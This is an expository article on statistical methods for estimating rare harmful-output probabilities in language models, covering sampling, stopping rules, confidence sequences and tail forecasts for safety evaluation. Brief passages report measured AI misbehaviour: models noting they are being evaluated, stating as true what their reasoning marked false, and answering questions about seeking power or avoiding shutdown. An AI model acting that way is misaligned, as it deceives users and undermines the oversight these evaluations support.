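# Estimating very small output probabilities in language models: importance sampling and adaptive stopping

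## What is being estimated, and why plain sampling is expensive

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Most of the differences are trivial, but a model that declines a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next try, and a model that serves millions of people has many chances to do so. Estimating the probability of such rare events is a statistical problem, and it is difficult almost entirely because of the computation required.

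The query is the input, and the target model is the model under test. A hit is an output that a judge, such as a keyword rule or a second language model, marks as showing the behavior in question. The quantity to estimate is the probability that one sampled output to a given query shows the behavior, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) named the elicitation probability. It can be tiny without being zero. The obvious way to estimate it is plain sampling, which means drawing n outputs from the target model and dividing the number of hits by n.

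### Two sources of randomness

Evaluators rarely care about one query alone, because users word the same request in many ways and the wording matters a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests from a benchmark, had another model paraphrase each one 25 times with no adversarial intent, and estimated the elicitation probability of every version. Paraphrasing moved the probability by several orders of magnitude. For the model Phi-4, one request went from about 9 × 10⁻⁷ in its original wording to 0.19 in the paraphrase with the highest estimate. (The highest of 25 noisy estimates will lean high, but not by a factor of 200,000.)

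So whether a test produces a hit depends on two draws: which query came up, and which output the model then gave. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with an identity from elementary probability, the law of total variance. Data variance comes from the choice of question, prediction variance from the choice of answer, and the total is their sum. Write p(x) for the elicitation probability of query x. If an evaluator draws N queries and takes K outputs from each, the variance of the measured average is

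Var[p(x)] / N + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (N × K)

where E stands for the average over queries. Raising K shrinks only the right-hand term, while adding queries shrinks both. An evaluator who wants the average over a population, and has a fixed number of outputs to spend, therefore does best with one output to each of many queries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) contains the same decomposition and the same advice, that more questions are the simplest route to a smaller error.

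If the evaluator cares only about these N queries, however, the left-hand term drops out and only repeated sampling helps. In its guidance AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions, and warns that evaluators may not make clear which they are estimating.

### Five quantities an evaluator may want

The question "How often does the model do this?" has at least five answers. Two hypothetical models are each asked the same 1,000 queries once. In model A every query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴, while in model B one query has a probability of 0.1 and the other 999 have zero.

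| Quantity | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for one query | p(x) | 10⁻⁴ for all | 0.1 for one, 0 for the rest |
| Average over queries | mean of p(x) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of queries above a threshold (here 1%) | fraction with p(x) > 0.01 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Largest value among n queries | max of p(x₁), …, p(xₙ) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one hit in n queries | 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)) | 9.5% | 10% |

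Jones and colleagues call the last three rows behavior frequency, worst-query risk and aggregate risk. The two models have the same average and nearly the same aggregate risk, but they pose different dangers. Someone who finds model B's bad query and repeats it will get a hit after about ten tries, while any query to model A takes about ten thousand.

A developer worried about total harm across ordinary traffic can mostly work with μ, the average probability of a harmful output per query. If n queries are drawn independently from one distribution and each gets a single output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ, which depends on the distribution only through μ. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day at a probability of 10⁻⁶ each, which produces an average of one harmful output a day. (Their footnote treats this average as the chance of at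 least one harmful output, which is really about 63% on any given day. The two agree only when the expected number is far below one.) The largest probability among the queries is harder to estimate. Testing a billion queries to find the worst one is impractical, so Jones and colleagues forecast its probability from the largest values in a much smaller set.

### The cost of counting hits

Take one query with elicitation probability p and draw n independent outputs. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). The estimate, hits divided by n, is right on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divide that by p to get the relative error, the typical size of the error as a fraction of the true value:

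√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np) when p is small.

The product np is the expected number of hits. The relative error is about 10% with a hundred hits, 32% with ten, and 100% with one. Halving the error takes four times as many outputs. For a single query, a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p outputs: roughly 10⁷ at p = 10⁻⁵, the figure in *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, and roughly 10¹¹ at p = 10⁻⁹, the figure in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). If outputs run to 500 tokens, 10⁷ of them make five billion tokens, and the judge has to read them all.

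Even 10,000 samples give an imprecise estimate of a small probability. At a true rate of 10⁻³, they yield about ten hits, and the exact 95% confidence interval for ten hits runs from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³, nearly a fourfold span. Angell and colleagues mention this interval (with an error in the upper exponent) as a reason to distrust their own 10,000-sample figures for the rarest queries.

The estimates get worse once np falls below one. With p = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 outputs, about 99 runs in 100 contain no hits and give an estimate of zero. The remaining run usually contains one hit and gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. Plain sampling is still unbiased, meaning that its estimates average to p over many runs, but no single run gives an estimate close to p.

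If none of n sampled outputs is a hit, the 95% upper bound on the true rate p is about 3/n. The chance of n clean outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to fellow surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for samples larger than 30. The stricter two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper end nearer 3.7/n.

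Ten thousand clean outputs therefore rule out only rates above 3 × 10⁻⁴. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million clean outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero when there are no hits. A clean run of 10,000 is compatible with a rate of 10⁻⁴ and with a rate of 10⁻¹². Over a billion queries, the first rate would produce about 100,000 hits and the second almost certainly none.

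The 3/n rule also requires the draws to be independent and to come from the distribution the evaluator wants to bound. Ten thousand clean outputs to one query bound only that query's probability, while one clean output to each of ten thousand randomly drawn queries bounds the average over queries. A thousand clean outputs to each of ten queries give a looser bound for each query and a poor bound on the average, because ten queries are a small sample no matter how many outputs are drawn for each.

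### Rates this small do occur

None of this would matter much if elicitation probabilities were always either zero or large. Angell and colleagues tested whether they are, using five safety-trained models and 313 queries from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. They added nothing to the queries to get around refusals. For each query, they took one greedy output, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then drew 10,000 random outputs, for a total of more than three million per model. A small language model fine-tuned for the benchmark scored each output from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

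| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy output | Queries with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sample size changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful outputs to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B at small sample sizes, but to more queries after about 1,000 outputs per query.

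Two features of the design could inflate the contrast. The columns differ in decoding as well as in number of tries, so some of the jump may come from switching away from greedy decoding. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to false alarms. If every output were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still produce at least one "hit" on 63% of queries. Angell and colleagues accept that judges err, but a uniform false-alarm rate high enough to explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74% would have pushed Olmo-3-7B to 74% as well, and it stayed at 17.9%. Much of the difference therefore has to come from the models, unless the judge errs far more on one model's style than on another's.

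A short evaluation can likewise estimate the average rate of unsafe outputs accurately and still miss half the queries that fail in a longer one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 queries from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, once with 5 outputs per query and again with 150. The share of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of queries with at least one unsafe output doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the unsafe share was 0.63% both times, while the number of failing queries rose from 84 to 290. Five outputs per query already give Qwen more than 2,000 unsafe outputs in total, enough to estimate the average. But by the arithmetic above, a query with a 1% elicitation probability has only a 5% chance of producing an unsafe output in five tries.

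### Deployment simulation, and where it loses resolution

The models in those experiments are small, but OpenAI has published rates from real use for much larger ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that amounts to plain sampling over a realistic distribution of queries. The method takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of replies it flags serves as a forecast of the rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

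The rates later measured for GPT-5.4 in real traffic ranged from 2.2 per 100,000 replies, for reasoning in which the model wrote that it was in an evaluation, to 322 per 100,000, for presenting as true something its own reasoning had marked as false. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues trace most of that error to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, which more samples would not have fixed.

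For rarer behavior, the sample size does limit what can be measured. OpenAI states that the method, in these experiments, cannot be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

The threshold is higher still for misbehavior that nobody has thought to look for. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior, they assumed that the audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. They also wanted 95% confidence across up to ten new kinds at once. The smallest rate they could rule out was therefore 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, or about 20 expected occurrences in the sample. The 3/n rule would give about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for the same sample, roughly seven times lower, because it requires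 only one sighting and covers only one kind of misbehavior.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) cite this loss of resolution as a motive for their rare-event method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. As a remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample toward conversations where misbehavior is more likely, then correcting for the skew. They add that this would not help with failures that arise only from a new model's new abilities if old conversations never use those abilities.

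Plain sampling needs 100/p outputs for 10% precision, and an evaluator can reduce that number in three ways. The first is to stop sooner. Many decisions depend only on whether the rate is above or below a threshold, and a clearly safe or clearly unsafe query may settle that long before the hundredth hit. The second is to concentrate samples on the queries and partial outputs most likely to lead to a hit. The third is to sample from another distribution that produces hits more often than the target model does, and to weight each hit by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the sampling distribution.

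## Deciding when to stop sampling a single query

When an evaluator repeatedly sends one query to the target model, the elicitation probability p stays the same, so the evaluator only has to decide when to stop. The stopping rule affects both how many outputs are sampled and how p should be estimated from the hits. For five hits in 50,000 outputs, the unbiased estimate of p is 5/50,000 if the evaluator had planned to sample 50,000 outputs, but 4/49,999, about a fifth lower, if the evaluator had planned to stop at the fifth hit.

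All the rules below assume that outputs are independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) warns that serving-side effects, such as shared state, can correlate repeated outputs, which makes the computed uncertainty too small.

### Fixed sample sizes and fixed precision

The simplest rule is to choose n in advance, but a sensible n depends on p, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. With n = 100,000, a query at p = 10⁻² gives about 1,000 hits, ten times what 10% precision requires, while a query at p = 10⁻⁶ gives none in nine runs out of ten.

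Some rules fix the absolute error, so they don't require knowing p. Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any quantity between 0 and 1, guarantees that ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) outputs put the estimate within ε of p with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400 outputs, whatever p is. But an error of 0.01 is useless when p is 10⁻⁴. Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, note that the rule is conservative for small p, and that converting it to a relative error would require a lower bound on p, which the evaluator does not have.

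Adaptive rules aimed at absolute precision have the same weakness. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling an item once a Bayesian interval for its score is narrow enough. In nine test settings it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and barely moved the scores. Pilditch recognizes the danger for rare events, so when the estimated rate is below 1% the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With the target of 0.05 used in those tests, the interval then has to be narrower than 0.01. A few hundred clean outputs are roughly enough for that, and a query with p = 10⁻³ will often supply them. (The lowest-scoring setting in the main experiment was near 5%, so the safeguard never came into play there. Pilditch tests it separately.)

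Stopping once the estimate stabilizes is worse. Broadwater suggests doing this, after roughly 20 to 50 samples. At p = 10⁻³, 50 samples will all miss the target output about 95% of the time, so the estimate stays at zero and looks stable.

### Stopping after a set number of hits

Since precision depends on the number of hits, an evaluator can fix that number and let the sample size vary. This is inverse binomial sampling: draw outputs until the r-th hit, and record the total number of outputs, N. Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, traces the idea to Haldane in 1945, along with the unbiased estimate

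(r − 1) / (N − 1).

Subtracting one from both r and N makes the estimate (r − 1)/(N − 1) average to p. If the r-th hit came on output N, the other r − 1 hits are equally likely to lie anywhere among the first N − 1 outputs, so the chance that the first output was a hit, given N, is (r − 1)/(N − 1). Averaged over N, this chance must equal p, the overall chance that the first output is a hit.

The relative precision hardly depends on p. For small p, the product N × p approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape r, whatever the value of p, and the ratio of the estimate to the truth is about (r − 1)/(Np). Mendo cites a proof that for r of at least 3, the mean squared relative error is below 1/(r − 2) for every p. The evaluator can therefore expect a relative error of about 1/√r before drawing any outputs. The average number of outputs needed is r/p, so it grows as p shrinks.

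| Hits r | Relative error, at most | Chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth | Average outputs at p = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 58% | 85% | 50,000 |
| 10 | 35% | 97% | 100,000 |
| 102 | 10% | over 99.9% | 1,020,000 |

The third column comes from the gamma approximation. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) covers guarantees of this kind, which depend on r but not on p. Ten hits are enough if only the order of magnitude matters.

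A strict guarantee costs more. By a theorem in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019), the estimate falls within a fraction β of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if sampling continues until the number of hits exceeds

(1 + β) ln(2/δ) / [(1 + β) ln(1 + β) − β].

A relative error of 10% at 95% confidence requires 839 hits, compared with about 384 under the usual normal approximation. A relative error of 50% requires 52. The expected number of samples depends on 1/p in the same way for the other relative-precision rules for yes/no trials that Wu and Kawai review.

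Inverse binomial sampling never ends if p is zero and takes too long if p is tiny, so the evaluator needs to cap the number of samples. The estimate is (r − 1)/(N − 1) if the r-th hit arrives by the cap, and the number of hits divided by the cap otherwise. Both formulas give the chance that the first output was a hit, given how the run ended, so the combined estimate is still unbiased. If a capped run has no hits, the estimate is zero, and the 3/n bound is then the useful result to report.

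### The first-hit trap

If an evaluator stops at the first misbehavior (r = 1), after N samples, and reports a rate of 1/N, the estimate is too high on average. The mean of 1/N is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which at p = 0.001 is about 0.0069, seven times the true rate. This factor grows roughly as ln(1/p) as the behavior gets rarer, reaching about 14 at p = one in a million.

Most runs come closer than that. At p = 0.001 the median run takes about 693 outputs and reports 0.0014. Lucky runs inflate the average. About 1% of runs produce a hit within ten outputs and so report a rate of at least 0.1, and they account for about 40% of the average. These are also the runs people are likely to write up. With more hits, the bias of the naive ratio r/N falls to about 11% at ten hits and 1% at a hundred. The bias can't be usefully corrected with a single hit, because the only unbiased estimate is then 1 if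 the first output is a hit and 0 otherwise.

The number of tries until the first hit is a useful quantity as long as it isn't inverted to estimate the hit probability p. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it directly as a safety measure. For independent outputs, it follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. If no hit appears before the budget runs out, the evaluator knows only that the number exceeds the budget. Medical statisticians call this censoring, as when a patient outlives a trial. Davidov and colleagues use methods from medical statistics to calibrate a lower bound on the number of tries, which requires setting each query's cap without looking at its outputs. The resulting 90% guarantee holds on average over queries drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, but not necessarily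 for any particular query.

### Testing against a threshold

Often the evaluator does not need p. A policy might accept a query at 10⁻⁴ and reject it at 10⁻³, and the only question is which side it is on. Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from 1945, answers this with a running score. After each output, add the logarithm of how much likelier that output is under the higher rate than under the lower one:

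- a hit adds ln(10⁻³/10⁻⁴) = 2.303
- a clean output adds ln(0.999/0.9999), which is about −0.0009

For error rates of 5% in both directions, the evaluator stops sampling and accepts the higher rate when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944, or stops and accepts the lower rate when it reaches −2.944.

With no hits, the score reaches the lower limit after about 3,270 clean outputs. Each hit raises the score by an amount that takes about 2,560 more clean outputs to cancel, so a query with one hit needs about 5,830 to reach the limit. One hit is never enough to accept the higher rate, but two are enough if the second arrives within about the first 1,840 outputs.

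A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 6,300 outputs, with three or more hits counting as evidence for the higher rate. Wald's test averages a little over 4,000 if the true rate is 10⁻⁴, and fewer if it is 10⁻³. The saving is useful but modest, because ruling out a rate of p takes at least about 3/p outputs with no hits. The appendix of *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) applies the test to a different problem, calculating how many tokens of text it takes to tell which of two language models predicts the text better.

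The error rates of Wald's test apply at the two named rates, and for a query at 4 × 10⁻⁴ the test could decide either way. The share of hits at stopping is also a poor estimate of p, for the same reason as in the first-hit trap, because runs that end after two early hits show a high share. An evaluator who wants an estimate of p as well as a decision needs another method for it.

### Why repeated looks spoil ordinary intervals

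In practice, evaluators watch results come in and stop when they seem conclusive. An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for this, because its 5% error rate applies to one look at a sample size chosen beforehand. Each additional look is another chance to be wrong.

Suppose a query's true rate is exactly 10⁻³, and an evaluator will clear it as soon as the ordinary 95% upper bound drops below 10⁻³. With no hits, that happens at about 3,000 outputs, and the chance of getting there is the intended 5%. If there is a hit, the evaluator keeps sampling. With one hit, the bound drops below the threshold at about 4,740 outputs, which adds 2.6 percentage points to the chance of a wrong clearance. With two hits, it does so at about 6,300, which adds another 1.8 points and brings the total to 9.4%. The total keeps growing as sampling continues. With no limit on sampling, the evaluator is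 certain to clear the query eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays over an endless sample.

One remedy is to fix in advance the number of times you check the results and require stronger evidence at each check. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) does this for benchmark scores, using methods from clinical trials. On a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, stopping at an interval of ±2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. The method uses a normal approximation, which is reasonable for scores based on hundreds of correct answers but poor for a count of zero, one or two hits.

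The alternative is a confidence sequence. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals, one after each observation, such that with probability at least 1 − α all of them contain the true value. This guarantee still holds if the evaluator checks the interval after each output, stops for any reason, and resumes later. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using confidence sequences to end a benchmark run once the model's accuracy is known well enough.

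### Bounds that use the small variance

Confidence sequences built on Hoeffding's inequality are not useful for rare behavior because their width depends only on n. They have to be wide enough for a fair coin, whose variance is 0.25, while a query at p = 10⁻⁴ has a variance of about 10⁻⁴, 2,500 times less. The table gives the number of outputs needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 10⁻⁴ when p is 10⁻⁴.

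| Bound | Looks allowed | Outputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | one | 1.8 × 10⁸ |
| Hoeffding-type sequence (Howard and colleagues) | any number | 5 × 10⁸ |
| Normal approximation with the true variance | one | 4 × 10⁴ |
| Empirical-Bernstein sequence (Howard and colleagues) | any number | 4.4 × 10⁵ |

The normal approximation is too optimistic here, since 4 × 10⁴ outputs contain only about four hits. Even so, the Hoeffding rows differ from the others by a factor of a thousand or more, and no other choice in this section matters as much.

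An empirical-Bernstein bound estimates the variance from the data. Before each output, the evaluator predicts its value using the average of the earlier ones, then adds up the squared prediction errors. For a rare behavior the predictions are all close to zero, so a clean output contributes almost nothing and a hit contributes about 1. The sum is therefore roughly the number of hits, h. The 95% sequence that Howard and colleagues write out has a half-width of approximately

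[1.7 √(h (ln ln 2h + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln 2h + 13] / n,

with h replaced by 1 when there are no hits. The leading term grows like √h/n, as it should. The constant 13 is a nuisance, though. After n clean outputs the upper limit is about 15/n, five times the 3/n of a single look. Howard and colleagues give other versions that can be tighter but need numerical solution.

### Intervals from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build tighter confidence sequences from an imaginary gambler. For every candidate value m of the true rate, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each output at odds that would be fair if the rate were m. If m is the true rate, no strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore discard m once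 the wealth reaches 20. At any moment, the confidence set contains the values not yet discarded. Each bet's size may depend on past outputs but not on the output being bet on.

Suppose the rate of a rare behavior seems lower than m = 10⁻³, and the evaluator wants to rule that value out. The evaluator then bets that outputs will not show the behavior.

- If the gambler stakes everything each time, wealth grows by a factor of about 1.001 per clean output and reaches 20 after about 3,000 of them. This is the 3/n rule again, now good at every look, but one hit wipes the gambler out.
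- Staking half takes about 6,000 clean outputs. A hit then only halves the wealth, and about 1,390 more clean outputs repair the damage.
- Staking about 90% multiplies wealth by 1.0009 per clean output and by 0.1 per hit, which is exactly the running score of Wald's test above.

The best stake depends on how rare the behavior is, and a good strategy estimates this as the outputs come in. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies the method to claims about the inner workings of neural networks and reports that betting sequences needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples than Hoeffding sequences. The saving should be larger for much rarer events. But the settings need checking, because Asiaee's strategy limits the bet parameter to one half, which would double the number of clean outputs needed to rule out a rate as too high. It would also take at least eight hits to rule out any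 rate as too low, however tiny, because a hit can multiply wealth by at most 1.5.

A confidence sequence, which stays valid at all times, is wider than an ordinary large-sample interval. Howard and colleagues put the difference at less than a factor of two over five orders of magnitude of sample size, so the same precision can take up to four times as many outputs. Each sequence can be tuned to be tightest at a chosen amount of data. One common type multiplies the standard error by about 3.0 at that point, compared with the usual 1.96, and by 3.6 when there is a hundred times more data. A rough guess at the final sample size is therefore good enough for tuning. For rare behavior, the relevant amount of data is the number of hits, and the factor of two does not hold when there are very few, as the 15/n limit shows.

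### A Hoeffding-type rule applied to model outputs

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a confidence sequence to decide whether a model should answer a question at all. The system draws answers to the same query, an automatic verifier marks each as valid or not, and after n answers the system computes the share of invalid ones plus or minus

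√( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).

If the upper end is at or below a chosen risk budget, the system declares the query feasible and returns the next answer it generates. It declines if the lower end is above the budget, or if neither condition is met within a maximum number of samples. Mohandas tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with a budget of 40%, at most 40 samples and δ = 0.05. The system declared all of the easy questions feasible, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

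A 40% budget is a very loose one, and the formula explains the choice. For a query that never produces an invalid answer, the best possible case, the number of samples needed to certify it is:

| Risk budget | Clean outputs needed by this rule | Clean outputs needed by the 3/n rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 |
| 1% | about 32,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3.4 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 350 million | 30,000 |

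The number of samples required grows with the square of 1/budget, when it should grow only in proportion to 1/budget. At a budget of 1%, the rule is impractical for answering a user's question, and below 0.1% it is impractical for nearly anyone. Mohandas defends Hoeffding bounds as robust to noisy verifiers, but the variance of a yes/no verdict depends only on how often it is yes, so a bound that exploits small variance needs no extra assumptions here.

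The reported averages are 9.3 samples for the easy questions and 6.1 for the hard ones, but under the formula no query can pass in fewer than 17 samples or fail in fewer than 7, so the experiments cannot have followed the printed rule exactly. The formula's bounds are also slightly too tight for its guarantee, because it allows an error of about δ/k at the k-th doubling of the sample, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. The corresponding bound from Howard and colleagues would need about 45,000 clean outputs at a 1% budget.

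### Matching the rule to the purpose

Inverse binomial sampling with a cap is the best default for reporting a numerical estimate. It gives the same relative error for common and rare behaviors, and the evaluator can state that error in advance.

Wald's test needs the fewest samples to show that a query's rate is below a threshold, if the evaluator can specify both an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one. An evaluator with only one limit can use a one-sided betting confidence sequence and sample until its upper end drops below that limit. The bets should be large, since most queries worth clearing will produce few hits or none.

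For ranking queries by rate, sampling each one until it produces a fixed number of hits is wasteful, because the queries with the lowest rates use the most outputs. Confidence sequences suit this better. Howard and colleagues describe them as a key ingredient in algorithms for picking the best of several options, and they let an evaluator drop a query once its interval lies wholly below another's. The guarantee must then hold for all the queries together, and the simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted error among them. With 300 queries, this raises the wealth needed to discard a value from 20 to 6,000, but the number of clean outputs needed rises only by a factor of 2.9.

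## Forecasting deployment risk from the highest-risk queries

The stopping rules above give the elicitation probability of a query the evaluator already has. A developer about to release a model also needs to know about queries nobody has sent yet.

Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries from the ten highest probabilities in a much smaller evaluation set. In a set of 1,000 queries, the evaluator only needs to know that the other 990 have lower probabilities, so sampling every query equally wastes most of the samples.

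### From probabilities to a straight line

The method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.

| p | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | −3.03 | −2.63 | −1.93 | −1.53 | −0.83 | 0.37 | 2.25 |

The score has no upper or lower limit, so any forecast score converts back to a valid probability. Let S(ψ) be the survival probability, the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores

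log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

In other words, each equal step up in score makes queries rarer by the same factor.

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends toward one of three families of distributions. One of these, the Gumbel, has an upper tail with this straight-line form. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel by analogy with training. A language model's log loss falls roughly in a straight line with the log of the computing power used, and searching more queries for the highest probability resembles using more computing power for optimization.

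The analogy is loose, and the theorem guarantees less than the method needs. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that normal and lognormal distributions also belong to the Gumbel family, yet their log survival curves bend. The straight line is therefore an assumption to check against the data.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m evaluation queries, convert to scores and sort them.
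2. Assign the i-th highest score a survival probability of i/(m + 1). (Jones and colleagues do not state this choice, but Schwarzer and Niekum inferred it from their plotted example.)
3. Fit a straight line to log survival against score for the ten highest scores, by ordinary least squares.
4. Find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The original paper prints the sign of b the wrong way round.)
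5. Convert back: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The result is the forecast of worst-query risk. The same line gives the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. That share is 1/n, where n is the number of queries at which the forecast worst-query risk equals the threshold. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing elicitation probabilities at random, using the evaluation set for ordinary queries and the line for the rarest ones.

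### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 queries, and the ten highest elicitation probabilities, in units of 10⁻⁴, are 30, 12, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.8 and 1.5. Their scores run from −1.76 to −2.18, and their log survival values run from −6.91 to −4.61. A least-squares fit gives a = −5.61 and b = −16.84.

For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log n is 11.51, so ψ = −(11.51 − 16.84)/(−5.61) = −0.95. The forecast probability that the worst query produces the behavior is therefore p = exp(−exp(0.95)) = 7.5%, although no query in the evaluation set had a probability above 0.3%.

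### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them as the evaluation set and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. The researchers compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that all the scores follow a normal distribution and computes the expected maximum from their mean and standard deviation.

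The average log error, in powers of ten, was 1.7 (roughly 50-fold) for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 (roughly 250-fold) for the log-normal fit. The Gumbel-tail method had 72% of its forecasts within a factor of ten. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

| Evaluation queries | Method | n = 10,000 | n = 50,000 | n = 90,000 |
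|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Gumbel-tail | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 100 | Log-normal | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | Gumbel-tail | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | Log-normal | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

With 100 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail method had a clear advantage only for the largest deployments. It improved much more with extra evaluation queries than the log-normal fit did. The last column is the least reliable, because 100,000 queries allow only one split with a deployment set of 90,000.

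The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the true maximum in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Both methods forecast the level that one query in n exceeds, and the highest of n queries lies above that level about 63% of the time. An unbiased method would therefore underestimate the maximum in about 63% of cases, rather than the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect. So the Gumbel-tail forecasts lean further toward overestimation than the comparison with 50% suggests, which is the safer direction to err in.

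Forecasts of the other two risks also beat the log-normal fit, with an average log error of 0.8 against 3.7 for the share of queries above a threshold, and 1.3 against 2.5 for aggregate risk. In a different test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The log errors were 0.06 and 0.12, but high probabilities limit how large a log error can be. On the questions where no evaluation probability exceeded 0.5, the errors were 0.19 and 0.28.

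### Three stand-ins for the elicitation probability

These tests needed millions of elicitation probabilities, too many to estimate by sampling. Jones and colleagues therefore used three different measures.

| Stand-in | Cost per query | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed harmful string | One pass through the model | Every other wording of the same information |
| Probability of a key word in that string, given the words before it | One pass | The chance that the model would start the answer that way |
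| Share of repeated samples that contain the key word | 100 or more full outputs | Rates too low to produce hits, and harmful answers without the key word |

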